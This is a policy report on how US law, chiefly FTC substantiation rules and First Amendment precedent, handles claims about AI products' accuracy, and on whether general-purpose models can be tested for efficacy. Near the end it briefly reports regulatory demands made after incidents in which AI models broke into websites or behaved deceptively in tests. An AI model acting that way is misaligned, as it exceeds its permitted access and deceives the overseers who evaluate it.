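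A false accuracy figure, like the one the FTC alleged against Workado, fails at the first step, while a true and properly tested figure passes. The invoice firm's 95 percent claim is harder to judge because it was true but untested. The FTC would call it misleading, since a specific figure implies that someone measured it. If a court agrees, the Constitution doesn't prevent the government from restricting the claim. Otherwise, the government has to explain why it needs to suppress a true statement.

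Courts have mostly accepted the FTC's approach. The FTC's 2002 *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* explains how its lawyers build a case. They establish what buyers would understand an advertisement to claim, show that the claim is false or lacks adequate support, and then show that it matters to buyers. When the meaning is unclear, they may survey shoppers. In 2002, such a survey cost $20,000 to $50,000 for an ordinary consumer product.

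Kraft challenged the first part of this method. It had advertised to parents that each slice of its cheese contained five ounces of milk. This implied that a slice had as much calcium as the milk, but processing removed some of it. Kraft argued that if the FTC could find implied claims without surveying anybody, advertisers would be afraid to make true statements. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1992. It found the implied claim reasonably clear from the advertisements and thought commercial speech was harder to deter than political speech. The second point makes some sense, since a company with a product to sell has a strong reason to keep advertising.

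### Health claims in court

The closest precedents for requiring approval of AI claims involve health claims on food and supplements. Sellers needed the FDA's permission to print a claim linking a nutrient to a disease, and the FDA gave it only when "significant scientific agreement" supported the claim. They could still sell the product without the claim.

In *Nutritional Health Alliance v. Shalala* (1998), a supplement group argued that making sellers wait for permission was unconstitutional in itself. The appeals court in New York upheld a wait of up to 540 days because the FDA needed time to evaluate the evidence and the deadline stopped it from delaying forever. The court did not decide whether the agency's standard for approving claims was too strict.

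The appeals court in Washington took up that question a year later, in *Pearson v. Shalala*. The FDA had rejected four claims, including one that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers. It argued that a claim without significant scientific agreement was inherently misleading. The court found this argument almost frivolous, because it assumed that shoppers would believe anything on a label. The court ruled that the FDA had to consider whether a disclaimer, such as a statement that the evidence was inconclusive, would keep a claim from misleading people. The agency could still ban a claim if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it, or if the agency could show that a disclaimer would only confuse people. The court noted that nobody had said the supplements were dangerous, and suggested that drugs might be different.

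The same court's 2015 decision about POM's pomegranate juice went further in the FTC's favor. POM's past claims had no protection because they were deceptive. For future disease claims, the court upheld the FTC's requirement of one randomized trial, but not two. Abbott had criticized both requirements the year before. The court also allowed weaker claims with a disclosure, which is broadly the solution in *Pearson*.

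*United States v. Caronia* (2012) involved a drug that the FDA had approved for narcolepsy. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but manufacturers weren't supposed to promote it for them. Alfred Caronia, a salesman, described such uses to a doctor who was secretly working with the government. The appeals court in New York threw out his conviction by two votes to one, holding that the government could not prosecute a company or its salespeople simply for truthfully promoting a lawful use. The majority said that if unapproved uses were so dangerous, the government could ban them. The dissenting judge warned that companies would have little reason to test a drug for a second use if they could promote it for that use anyway.

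### Which rules are most at risk

For a product like the invoice program, the legally riskiest design would let the firm sell the program but ban any accuracy claim that an agency hadn't approved. *Nutritional Health Alliance* suggests that a short wait with a deadline could survive a court challenge. But if the firm wanted to advertise that "our engineers estimate 95 percent, though we haven't run a formal test", an agency would struggle to justify suppressing the claim under *Pearson*, because it is true and discloses the lack of a formal test.

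The substantiation rule is legally much safer, because the FTC acts only against claims it can show to be deceptive, and sellers can avoid FTC action by claiming less. The rule becomes riskier when it applies one standard to every claim. A law requiring two independent trials for every AI accuracy figure would have the same weakness as the two-trial requirement that POM defeated in court.

Banning the untested program itself may be easier to defend, though it looks more drastic. The government would regulate what the firm sells, as it does with drugs, and use the firm's advertising only as evidence of what the program is for. *Caronia* would still leave a gap in a system that approves programs for specific uses. A company could get its AI approved for finding broken wrists, then truthfully tell hospitals that it also finds broken ankles. To close the gap, lawmakers would have to restrict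 the second use itself, not just the company's claims about it, and many hospitals would object.

A chatbot is different because it produces language. In a joint filing, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign on technology and civil liberties, argue that a developer exercises editorial judgment when it trains and instructs a model. They cite Supreme Court decisions protecting video games and social media platforms' selection of posts. If they are right, requiring approval for a chatbot would resemble requiring a license for a newspaper, which the Constitution almost never allows. The law isn't settled, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Product approval is among the safest designs for the invoice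 program, but for a general assistant it could be the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

Compelled disclosure has the best legal prospects if it is limited to facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to disclose that clients might still owe court costs. The government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. A rule requiring the invoice firm to state how many and what kind of invoices it had tested would probably qualify. So would the supplement label's statement that no agency has evaluated a claim.

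The three groups accept that some disclosures of this kind could be lawful, such as a standard fact sheet about each model or the standing instructions that a developer gives it. They think benchmarks are still too unreliable for the government to require, and that forcing companies to publish the scores today would probably raise constitutional problems. But they think benchmarks can help support claims that developers choose to make, and the substantiation rule already requires support for such claims. On this point, some of the government's strongest critics agree with the FTC's traditional practice.

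### An implied promise of accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed that selling an AI assistant generally implies a claim about what it can do. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) followed an order from President Trump to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

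In its proposal, the FTC argues that AI companies have spent years telling the public, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output possible, so buyers expect an assistant to aim for accurate answers. FKKS's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC took its evidence of this promise from the companies' own marketing. A company that secretly steers its model toward an ideological objective may therefore be deceiving buyers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. It could avoid liability by prominently disclosing that objective.

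As DiResta explains, a wrong answer doesn't break the law by itself. A company could break it by misrepresenting how often its system is wrong, or by designing the system to put an undisclosed goal ahead of what users expect.

The theory could reach well beyond ideology. A company that advertises "the smartest assistant" ordinarily needs no evidence, because the phrase is puffery. But if selling the assistant also implies that it aims at accurate answers, the company needs evidence for that, whatever its advertisements say. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), Kevin Moriarty, a former adviser to the FTC's previous chair, points out that the same reasoning would cover other things users might expect, such as product recommendations that serve them and not an advertiser. He calls this a "fairly aggressive theory" for an administration that wants less AI regulation. He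 also sees a legal weakness. In *International Harvester*, the FTC refused to treat a seller's mere silence as deceptive, because doing so would expand the definition of deception almost without limit.

A buyer would learn little about efficacy from the implied promise, because it concerns what the developer is trying to do. Two developers may try equally hard to make an accurate assistant, even if one assistant gets 70 percent of questions right and the other gets 95 percent. A company could keep the promise by showing that it hadn't told its model to favor anything over accuracy, without ever measuring the model's accuracy.

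### The government as judge of truth

Groups that rarely agree opposed the FTC's AI policy proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Thierer and Purnell, who share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws, warned against "algorithmic speech policing". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

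In their filing, the three groups imagine the same policy for newspapers, which also tell readers that they aim to report the truth. If an agency could make a paper either change its editorial choices or print a prominent warning about its ideology, people would see that as censorship. The FTC has taken the same view. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), it declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to evaluate the news itself.

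The groups also object that the FTC's standard is not neutral. The agency's examples of distortion include training a model to correct "historical injustices" and putting "equity" ahead of accuracy. A future FTC with different politics could use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines. They say the required disclaimer wouldn't help, because a company would have to describe its own values as contrary to accuracy, which is not an uncontroversial fact.

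Opponents' strongest objection is that the FTC requires companies to substantiate their claims, yet the proposal cites no survey, consumer study or complaint data to show what people expect from AI. The marketing it quotes also varies. xAI sold its Grok assistant as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", so buyers who see both advertisements might reasonably expect different products.

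Industry had a more practical complaint. Beaudet wrote about a filing by the Digital Chamber, a trade association, and objected that the proposal treats work to reduce bias as potentially deceptive. The Chamber's members adjust facial recognition systems to work equally well on Black and white faces. This makes the systems more accurate, so treating bias reduction and accuracy as opposites would discourage testing that an efficacy rule should encourage.

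Moriarty offers the best defense of the proposal, although he dislikes its politics. He reads it as covering companies' claims about their models, not the models' output, so a developer may give a chatbot any outlook as long as it doesn't promise a different one. Ordinary deception law works this way, and the three groups accept it for claims like Workado's. The defense is convincing when a company has made a specific promise. If a developer advertises that its chatbot takes no political instructions but has secretly given it some, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the instructions.

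It is less convincing when the FTC itself has supplied the promise. To show that a company had steered its model away from accuracy, the agency would often have to decide what the accurate answer was, including on subjects where the administration has strong views. An approval agency would have even more power, since it could hold up a new assistant until the developer changed the answers officials disliked. That is a strong reason to exclude general assistants from any approval rule and limit it to tasks with a checkable answer. The three groups themselves say that accuracy is easy to understand when software diagnoses medical cases that experts have already labeled.

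The proposal has not taken effect. The FTC voted 2–0 to publish it and took comments until July 31, but no final version had appeared by early December 2026. Even a final version would have limited legal force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue (BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026). To enforce its theory, the FTC would have to bring a case against a particular company and prove that buyers had understood the promise the statement describes.

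## What the enforcement record shows

The FTC has caught AI companies making false claims about what their products can do. Most of these companies are small, and the FTC has often acted two years or more after the claims began. The leading developers of general-purpose models have also faced investigations and lawsuits, but mostly over safety.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98.3 percent accurate, but testing on non-academic text showed 53.2 percent accuracy, according to a footnote in Mufarrige's *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). Workado also told customers it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the training material consisted only of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection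 Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). Abstracts are short and formal and mostly follow the same pattern, so a program can learn to tell a researcher's abstract from one written by ChatGPT without learning much about the marketing copy that Workado's customers were checking.

When the FTC announced the case, Mufarrige said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". The agency's formal analysis of the settlement is more precise: the 53 percent figure applies to non-academic text written by AI. At that rate, the detector would have caught about 53 of 100 AI-written blog posts and passed the rest as human. The figure doesn't measure how often it mislabeled human writing as AI, a mistake that could lead to a freelancer losing a job. A detector that labeled everything as AI would have scored 100 percent on AI-written text and been useless, so anyone testing such a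 product needs both error rates.

The FTC called the test independent in its announcement but internal in Mufarrige's footnote. If Workado ran the test itself, it had a clear warning that its advertising was wrong. Whoever ran the test, the company broke the law if it lacked adequate evidence.

The settlement covers any Workado product that detects AI-generated or AI-altered text, images or video. According to the FTC's summary, Workado must have "competent and reliable evidence that is sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" to support any claim about how well such a product works. The order, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, requires that evidence when Workado first makes a claim "and each time such representation is made thereafter". Workado also had to email customers about the settlement, and it must send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The order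 lasts 20 years.

The terms the FTC announced include no fine and no refunds. If Workado breaks the order, each violation could cost it up to $53,088.

The FTC's case against Workado probably took at least 22 months. FTC file numbers normally begin with the fiscal year in which the agency opened the matter, and Workado's begins with 23, so the investigation probably started by September 2023. The FTC issued the final order on August 21, 2025, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*. In that time, AI companies released several generations of the models whose writing Workado's detector was supposed to recognize.

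Workado is the best evidence that the substantiation rule can deal with a false accuracy figure. The FTC needed no new law to obtain an order that requires the right kind of proof. But the case would have given a company deciding in 2023 whether to pay for a proper test little reason to do so.

### How many cases there are

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted 13 FTC cases over AI washing from 2024 to late May 2026, or about one every ten weeks. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) gave the same total in late August.

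Other lawyers report far more activity. Fleischaker's *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (2026) says the FTC began more than a dozen such cases in 2025 alone. *FTC Brings Dozen AI-Washing Enforcement Cases* (2026), a press release from the legal directory Global Law Experts, says "at least a dozen".

These counts can't all use the same definition. The FTC announced five AI cases in September 2024, in a sweep it called Operation AI Comply. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) found only three new cases between April 2025 and early February 2026. The higher figures may include settlements of older cases, or may report a running total as a single year's. Lawyers also disagree about which cases to count. Mufarrige includes Cleo AI, which agreed to pay $17 million, but that case was mainly about cash advances that were smaller and slower than advertised. This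 report uses DLA Piper's count of 13 below.

### Products that fell short

Besides Workado, four companies sold working products that the FTC said could not do what they advertised, or that nobody had tested properly. The agency brought all four cases under its previous chair, Lina Khan.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which was supposed to produce legal documents and advice without a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the software's work was as good as a lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to check it. The agency could therefore challenge the claim without evaluating any of the documents. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

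Evolv makes security scanners for schools, stadiums and other public places. It claimed that its AI would detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items, so people could walk through without emptying their bags. According to the FTC, the scanners missed weapons and stopped people for carrying laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, a student got a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school and stabbed another student. Evolv's settlement with the FTC, announced in November 2024, required no payment but allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

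A school can make such a scanner more sensitive, but the scanner will then flag more students who have no weapon. The school would learn very little from a single accuracy figure, because it needs to know how many knives the scanner misses at a setting that still lets students get to class on time.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and created the other images by altering those, but IntelliVision paid nothing.

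accessiBe sold a plug-in that was supposed to use AI to make any website meet the standard guidelines for people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that it often didn't, and that the company had presented paid reviews as independent. accessiBe paid $1 million.

These cases support the argument that buyers can't judge some products for themselves. A school doesn't know about the knives its scanner has missed, and a sighted shop owner has little reason to notice that a blind customer can't use the checkout page. All of these products could have been tested before they went on sale. The legal service would have been the hardest to test, because lawyers would first have had to agree on which tasks to set and how to mark them.

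### Technology that did not exist

Cox Media Group, a broadcasting and marketing company, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox claimed that AI could pick out useful conversations overheard by people's phones, televisions and smart speakers, then target ads at those people within a chosen area. It also said those people had consented. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, and many of the addresses were outside the areas customers had paid for.

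Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The FTC (2026) announced on August 27 that the orders were final. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that the companies began selling the service in 2023 and had mostly stopped by mid-2024, about two years before the orders became binding. Refunds can still help the businesses that bought the service, but the orders came too late to prevent most of the sales.

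The orders do contain one useful protection against hidden test results. Each company must keep any test or study that contradicts its claims, along with the evidence it relies on. POM Wonderful would have found it harder to advertise its one favorable study if investigators could have requested the unfavorable ones this way.

DLA Piper also notes that the FTC charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox deceptive marketing material. The agency had narrowed that legal theory when it canceled the Rytr order, but the theory still applies to a supplier that writes the false claims itself.

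Requiring proof before sale would have stopped Active Listening if Cox had applied for approval, because the service would have failed the simplest demonstration. But a company willing to make up a product might also ignore the requirement or fake the results. An approval system helps against such sellers mainly by giving customers a list of approved products to check and letting the government act against an unlisted product without proving that it doesn't work.

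### Promises of income

Several of the FTC's largest AI judgments involve sellers who promised that customers would make money. FBA Machine guaranteed people an income from online stores run with AI-powered software. According to DiResta, the FTC alleged that the company defrauded customers of more than $15 million. Click Profit promised thousands of dollars a month from "an automated, AI-powered system".

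Air AI mainly sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service representatives. The FTC's case focused on claims about how much buyers would earn with it, and on refund guarantees that the company allegedly didn't honor. Mufarrige said the buyers didn't make the promised profits or even get their money back.

Growth Cave sold software that it said would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. The FTC alleged that users had to upload their own advertisements, set their own appointments and write the messages to potential customers. DLA Piper reports that the proposed orders bar the defendants from misrepresenting that AI will increase a product's profits, effectiveness or efficiency. The FTC used nearly the same wording in three earlier cases.

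An efficacy test for AI would do little to stop these sellers. Air AI's software might have handled phone calls well and still left its buyers without customers. The FTC's ordinary rules against business opportunity scams suit such cases better. Counting them as AI cases overstates how much the agency checks what AI can do.

### What the companies paid

The cases differ a great deal in how much money the FTC obtained. The figures for FBA Machine and Air AI are DiResta's.

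| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Time taken | Money ordered | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Detects AI text with 98 percent accuracy | About 53 percent on non-academic AI text | At least 22 months from the likely start of the investigation to the order | None | None |
| DoNotPay | Software can do a lawyer's work | No test against a lawyer's work | At least three years from the first affected subscriptions to the order | $193,000 | $193,000 |
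| Evolv | Scanner finds weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons and flagged harmless items | About two and a half years from the first affected school contracts to the settlement | None, but some schools could cancel | None |
| IntelliVision | Highly accurate face recognition without bias | Not enough evidence for either claim | Weeks from complaint to final order | None | None |
| accessiBe | Makes any website accessible | Often failed to do so | Under four months from complaint to final order | $1 million | $1 million |
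| Cox and two partners | AI targets ads using overheard conversations | No voice data, only email lists | About three years from the first sales to the orders | $930,000 | $930,000, held in escrow before the orders were final |
| FBA Machine | AI-run stores guarantee income | Buyers did not earn it | About a year from lawsuit to settlement | $15.7 million | Only part, because the company could not pay the rest |
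| Air AI | Buyers will earn substantial income | Unsupported earnings claims and false refund guarantees | Under a year from lawsuit to settlement | $18 million | Unclear |

The short times in the table start from the FTC's complaint, which usually comes at the end of an investigation, so we can infer little from them about how long customers had been relying on the claim.

The five companies whose products fell short of their claims paid a total of less than $1.2 million, while the judgments against FBA Machine and Air AI come to $33.7 million. Customers will recover less than those two judgments suggest. When a defendant can't pay, the FTC often suspends part of the judgment, and the defendant owes the rest only if it lied about its finances. A seller that has already spent its customers' money may therefore return very little of it, even after a large judgment.

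The difference also reflects the FTC's legal powers. For about forty years, the agency won most of its refunds for consumers by suing in federal court under one section of its governing law. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section does not let the agency collect money for consumers. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) again asks Congress to restore the power.

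To get refunds from a company whose only violation is a deceptive claim, the FTC now has to win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second case in federal court, where it must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the company has broken a specific FTC rule, such as the ones on business opportunities and telemarketing, the agency can go straight to court. Sellers who promise income often break those rules, but no similar rule covers the accuracy of a text detector.

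Even the slower route has become less certain. PPC Land reports that in March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's in-house order against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and questioned the agency's practice of judging deceptive advertising cases itself. Settlements don't depend directly on that practice, but companies have less reason to agree to a large payment if they think the FTC would struggle to win one.

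### Investors and state officials

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, can act against a false capability claim even when no customer has complained. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well, but the SEC found that Delphia had no such capability.

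In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold AI that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. Presto had said that the system removed the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that most orders still required human help. The company paid no penalty, partly because it was in financial trouble. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges in a few cases. In April 2025 they charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he told investors AI was completing purchases when workers abroad were doing it by hand.

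Fleischaker reports that an SEC unit for new technologies treats false AI claims as a priority. But the SEC's cases mostly concern whether the AI existed or did the work, which investigators can check in company records. A text detector that performs badly would interest the agency only if its maker had misled investors about it.

The most relevant state case involves Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarizes patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. At least four large Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI has made up. The Texas attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. In a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces agreed to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, or to hire an independent auditor.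 It denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

To support such a figure with 95 percent confidence, the company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes per summary, this would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. A buyer who did that calculation would have had good reason to ask how Pieces got its number. The hospitals apparently adopted the software without a satisfactory answer, even though hospitals are among the most expert customers an AI company can have.

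Here, proof before sale would have had a clear advantage over later enforcement. A reviewer could have asked for the test, seen that it was too small, and made the company advertise a more modest figure before the software summarized anyone's records. The Texas settlement may improve the company's future claims, but hospitals can't use it to find out which of their past summaries were wrong.

### Competitors, customers and the industry's own reviewers

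Competitors can sue over false advertising without waiting for an agency, and a court can order a company to stop a campaign before the trial. The law firm Troutman explains such a suit is easiest when a claim is literally false, as when a product advertised as "AI-powered" contains no AI, because the court can then presume that buyers were deceived. If a claim is only misleading, the competitor usually needs a consumer survey. The firm says competitors are increasingly willing to sue over AI washing, but its main example is a suit by customers. A competitor also has to consider what the defendant will say about the competitor's own advertising.

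That customer suit was against Apple, which had promoted new AI features for the iPhone 16 that were not ready when people bought the phone. In May 2026 Apple and the plaintiffs filed a proposed $250 million settlement covering roughly 37 million phones. Eligible buyers could receive between $25 and $95 per phone. The fund is less than $7 per covered phone, so it can pay even the $25 minimum only if most owners don't file claims.

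The $250 million is far more than any company in the table had to pay, but Apple took in that much roughly every five hours in fiscal 2025, when its sales were about $416 billion. AI Now's complaint that large technology companies can treat penalties as a business expense seems fair in this case. The case also concerned whether the features were available, which is much easier to prove than whether they worked well.

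Earlier, in April 2025, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Apple change or drop its "available now" claim for features it hadn't yet released. Apple disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it. Later that spring, the Division ruled on Microsoft's Copilot productivity figures, and Microsoft also agreed to follow its recommendations. The reviews took months rather than years and involved two of the largest companies in the world.

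According to the law firm Katten, the Division opened all of its AI cases itself, without waiting for a competitor to complain. The Division can't fine anyone or order refunds, and an advertiser can refuse to take part, although the Division may then refer the matter to the FTC. This works well for companies that care about their reputation with regulators and advertisers, but it probably would have had very little effect on FBA Machine.

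### What more money and staff could do

One interpretation of this record is that the substantiation rule works but the FTC can't enforce it often enough. Existing law covered false accuracy figures, invented technology and promises of income, and the FTC obtained settlements in every case in the table. But the agency calls itself small, and in August 2026 only two of its five commissioner seats were filled.

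Some of the checking would also be cheap. An investigator could test Workado's detector with a subscription and a few hundred texts from known authors. Buying and testing 100 AI products a year at an average of $20,000 each would cost the FTC $2 million, less than half a percent of its 2023 budget. If it chose some of the products at random, it would also learn what share of advertised figures are false. Nobody now knows that share, or whether the 13 cases are most of the serious ones or a tiny fraction of them.

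But more staff alone wouldn't make the penalties large enough. Suppose a false claim earns a company $500,000 in profit, and the FTC catches one such company in 20. The agency would have to take more than $10 million from each company it caught to make lying unprofitable on average. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and Workado paid nothing. Legal fees and bad publicity also discourage false claims, but probably not enough to deter a seller that few people have heard of.

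Companies show some signs of paying attention anyway. Law firms now tell their clients to test AI claims before advertising them and to keep the results, and some clients presumably do. But DLA Piper quotes FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying in December 2025, more than a year after Operation AI Comply, that AI companies' claims are "not infrequently" "wildly inaccurate". Neither observation measures deterrence, because an agency can't count the false claims that companies decided not to make.

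Congress could restore the FTC's power to collect refunds, which would help with every kind of deceptive claim. The FTC could also write a narrow rule on advertised AI accuracy figures, which would let it seek money for a company's first violation. Mufarrige says he supports narrowly tailored rules when there is strong evidence of a clearly defined market failure. A random audit might supply that evidence for AI.

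Larger penalties would give companies a better reason to run tests, but if a company skipped them anyway, customers would still be the first to discover a failure. That may be acceptable for a writing detector, but it is a serious weakness for software that summarizes patients' records.

### The companies the FTC hasn't charged

A less favorable interpretation is that enforcement works mainly against small sellers with checkable claims. None of the companies in the table makes a leading general-purpose model. Cox is a large company, but the AI it advertised did not exist.

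The FTC has been investigating OpenAI, one of the large developers, under consumer protection law since 2023, according to Claims Journal (2025). FKKS's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* reports that the agency asked for all advertisements and public statements about the capabilities and accuracy of OpenAI's products, along with any research on how consumers understood them. The FTC would need these documents for a case about efficacy, but it had not announced one by October 2026.

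In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to answer questions for a study of how chatbots affect children and teenagers. Some questions cover how the companies advertise what their chatbots can do. Such studies can take years, but the agency may use what it learns to open an investigation.

The FTC sent new demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026, after several incidents in which their models broke into websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency also plans to make top executives testify about their products. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc,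 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the same day as the demands, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot is. A company could lose such a case even if its chatbot did everything it was sold to do very well.

Several things could explain why the large developers haven't faced an efficacy case. They may exaggerate less than small companies do, or keep better evidence. They often advertise accurate but limited benchmark scores alongside slogans that count as puffery. They can also afford to litigate, and a two-member commission may prefer cases that settle. Politics may matter too. Ferguson told Congress in April 2026 that the FTC shouldn't be an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Workado's is the only case in the table that the FTC has brought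 under Ferguson over a working product's performance.

The decision on Microsoft shows that the law is not the only cause of this gap. Copilot is a general-purpose assistant, and the reviewers had no way to measure everything it can do. But Microsoft had made a specific claim about productivity, so they only had to decide whether a survey of users' opinions supported it. The FTC could likewise ask a large developer for the evidence behind any figure in its advertising. Twenty such requests a year would cost little and would apply the rule to the developers with most of the customers.

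But the FTC can only ask a company for evidence of the claims it makes. Many people buy a general-purpose assistant because they have heard it is good at almost everything, which the developer may never have claimed in a testable form. An approval agency would face the same problem unless it could decide which tasks the assistant has to do well, and how well.

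## Whether the efficacy of a general-purpose model can be tested

A drug trial tests one product for one purpose. It measures an outcome chosen in advance, in a defined group of patients, some of whom don't get the drug. The developer of a general-purpose model names no single use for it and can't list the tasks people will give it, so nobody can measure whether the model works in general. But researchers can pick one task, an outcome, and a group of users, and give the model to only some of them. They have already run controlled trials of AI assistants this way. The harder problem is finishing a trial before the model is out of date, because developers replace their models every few months.

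### A stated use

A drug company has to say what its drug is for, and that limits what it must prove. AI developers prefer to market their models as useful for many tasks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and claimed the best results available in software engineering, science and professional work. Its examples included filling in a tax form, searching for a pediatrician and finding low-carb snacks. An agency that wanted proof of efficacy would first have to decide which of these uses to test.

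Drugs can have several uses too, and the efficacy review of the 1960s graded each use separately. An agency could likewise test Astra on tax forms without evaluating any claim about pediatricians. The comparison is weaker after the sale because, although doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, people would use a general assistant for thousands of untested tasks on the first day.

Stating a product's intended use also doesn't settle what it means for the product to work. Raji and colleagues considered three definitions and found a problem with each. A product might be fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. It might meet the seller's own specifications, but the seller can choose specifications that don't solve the buyer's problem. Or it might meet the expectations of everyone affected, but that definition is broad enough to include ethical complaints about products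 that work. The second problem matters most for general-purpose models, because a developer with hundreds of possible tests can pick the ones that favor its model.

### An agreed outcome

A heart drug trial might count heart attacks and deaths over five years, and few people would dispute that those outcomes matter. For AI, the AI Now Institute finds no consensus on what counts as efficacy, and warns against measures based mainly on profit or growth. A program that halves the time an employer spends on job applications works well for the employer, but the applicants would rather know whether it picks the best people.

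Some tasks have a right answer. An invoice either contains a billing error or doesn't, so a claim like "catches 95 percent of billing errors" can be tested by counting. Longer work usually calls for judgment, and the choice of judge can change the result. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of AI-written software fixes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. People who maintain the software reviewed the fixes and would have rejected roughly half. The automated tests check whether the code runs correctly, but the maintainers also cared about how easy it would be to maintain. A company could defend either measure, but a buyer who saw only the test results would expect too much.

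### A fixed product

AI customers often get a different version of a model from the one that was tested, whereas patients who take an approved drug get the same substance that the company tested. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, some users complained that it stopped during long tasks to ask odd questions, or repeated steps in loops, although early reviews had been better. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), an OpenAI employee attributed part of the difference to changes OpenAI made in the last days before launch, after early testers had used the model. A drug company that changed its formula that late would have to show that its earlier test results still applied.

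Customers can also change the product. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering, and more reasoning costs more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Astra scored 62, but TecStudio puts the cost per task at $26.50 for Fable and $4 for Astra. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable also scores 62 at its second-highest setting. An advertisement that calls Fable the better model is therefore true only for customers who pay for the top setting.

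Developers can make a model much easier to test by keeping a dated version available unchanged, as several already do for business customers. A researcher can then test that version at a stated setting. The result wouldn't apply to the ordinary chatbot, whose users get whatever version the company is running that day.

### A defined population

Drug trials specify which patients can take part, so doctors know whom the results cover. In a test of AI, the equivalent of the patient population is usually a collection of inputs, such as invoices, questions or passages of text.

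Suppose a company tests its detector of AI-written text on 300 passages, and the detector classifies 294 of them, or 98 percent, correctly. If its true accuracy on that kind of text is *p*, chance typically moves the test result by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/300), the standard error. The 95 percent interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed 98 percent lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. It runs from about 95.7 to 99.1 percent, so the company has decent evidence for claiming "over 95 percent".

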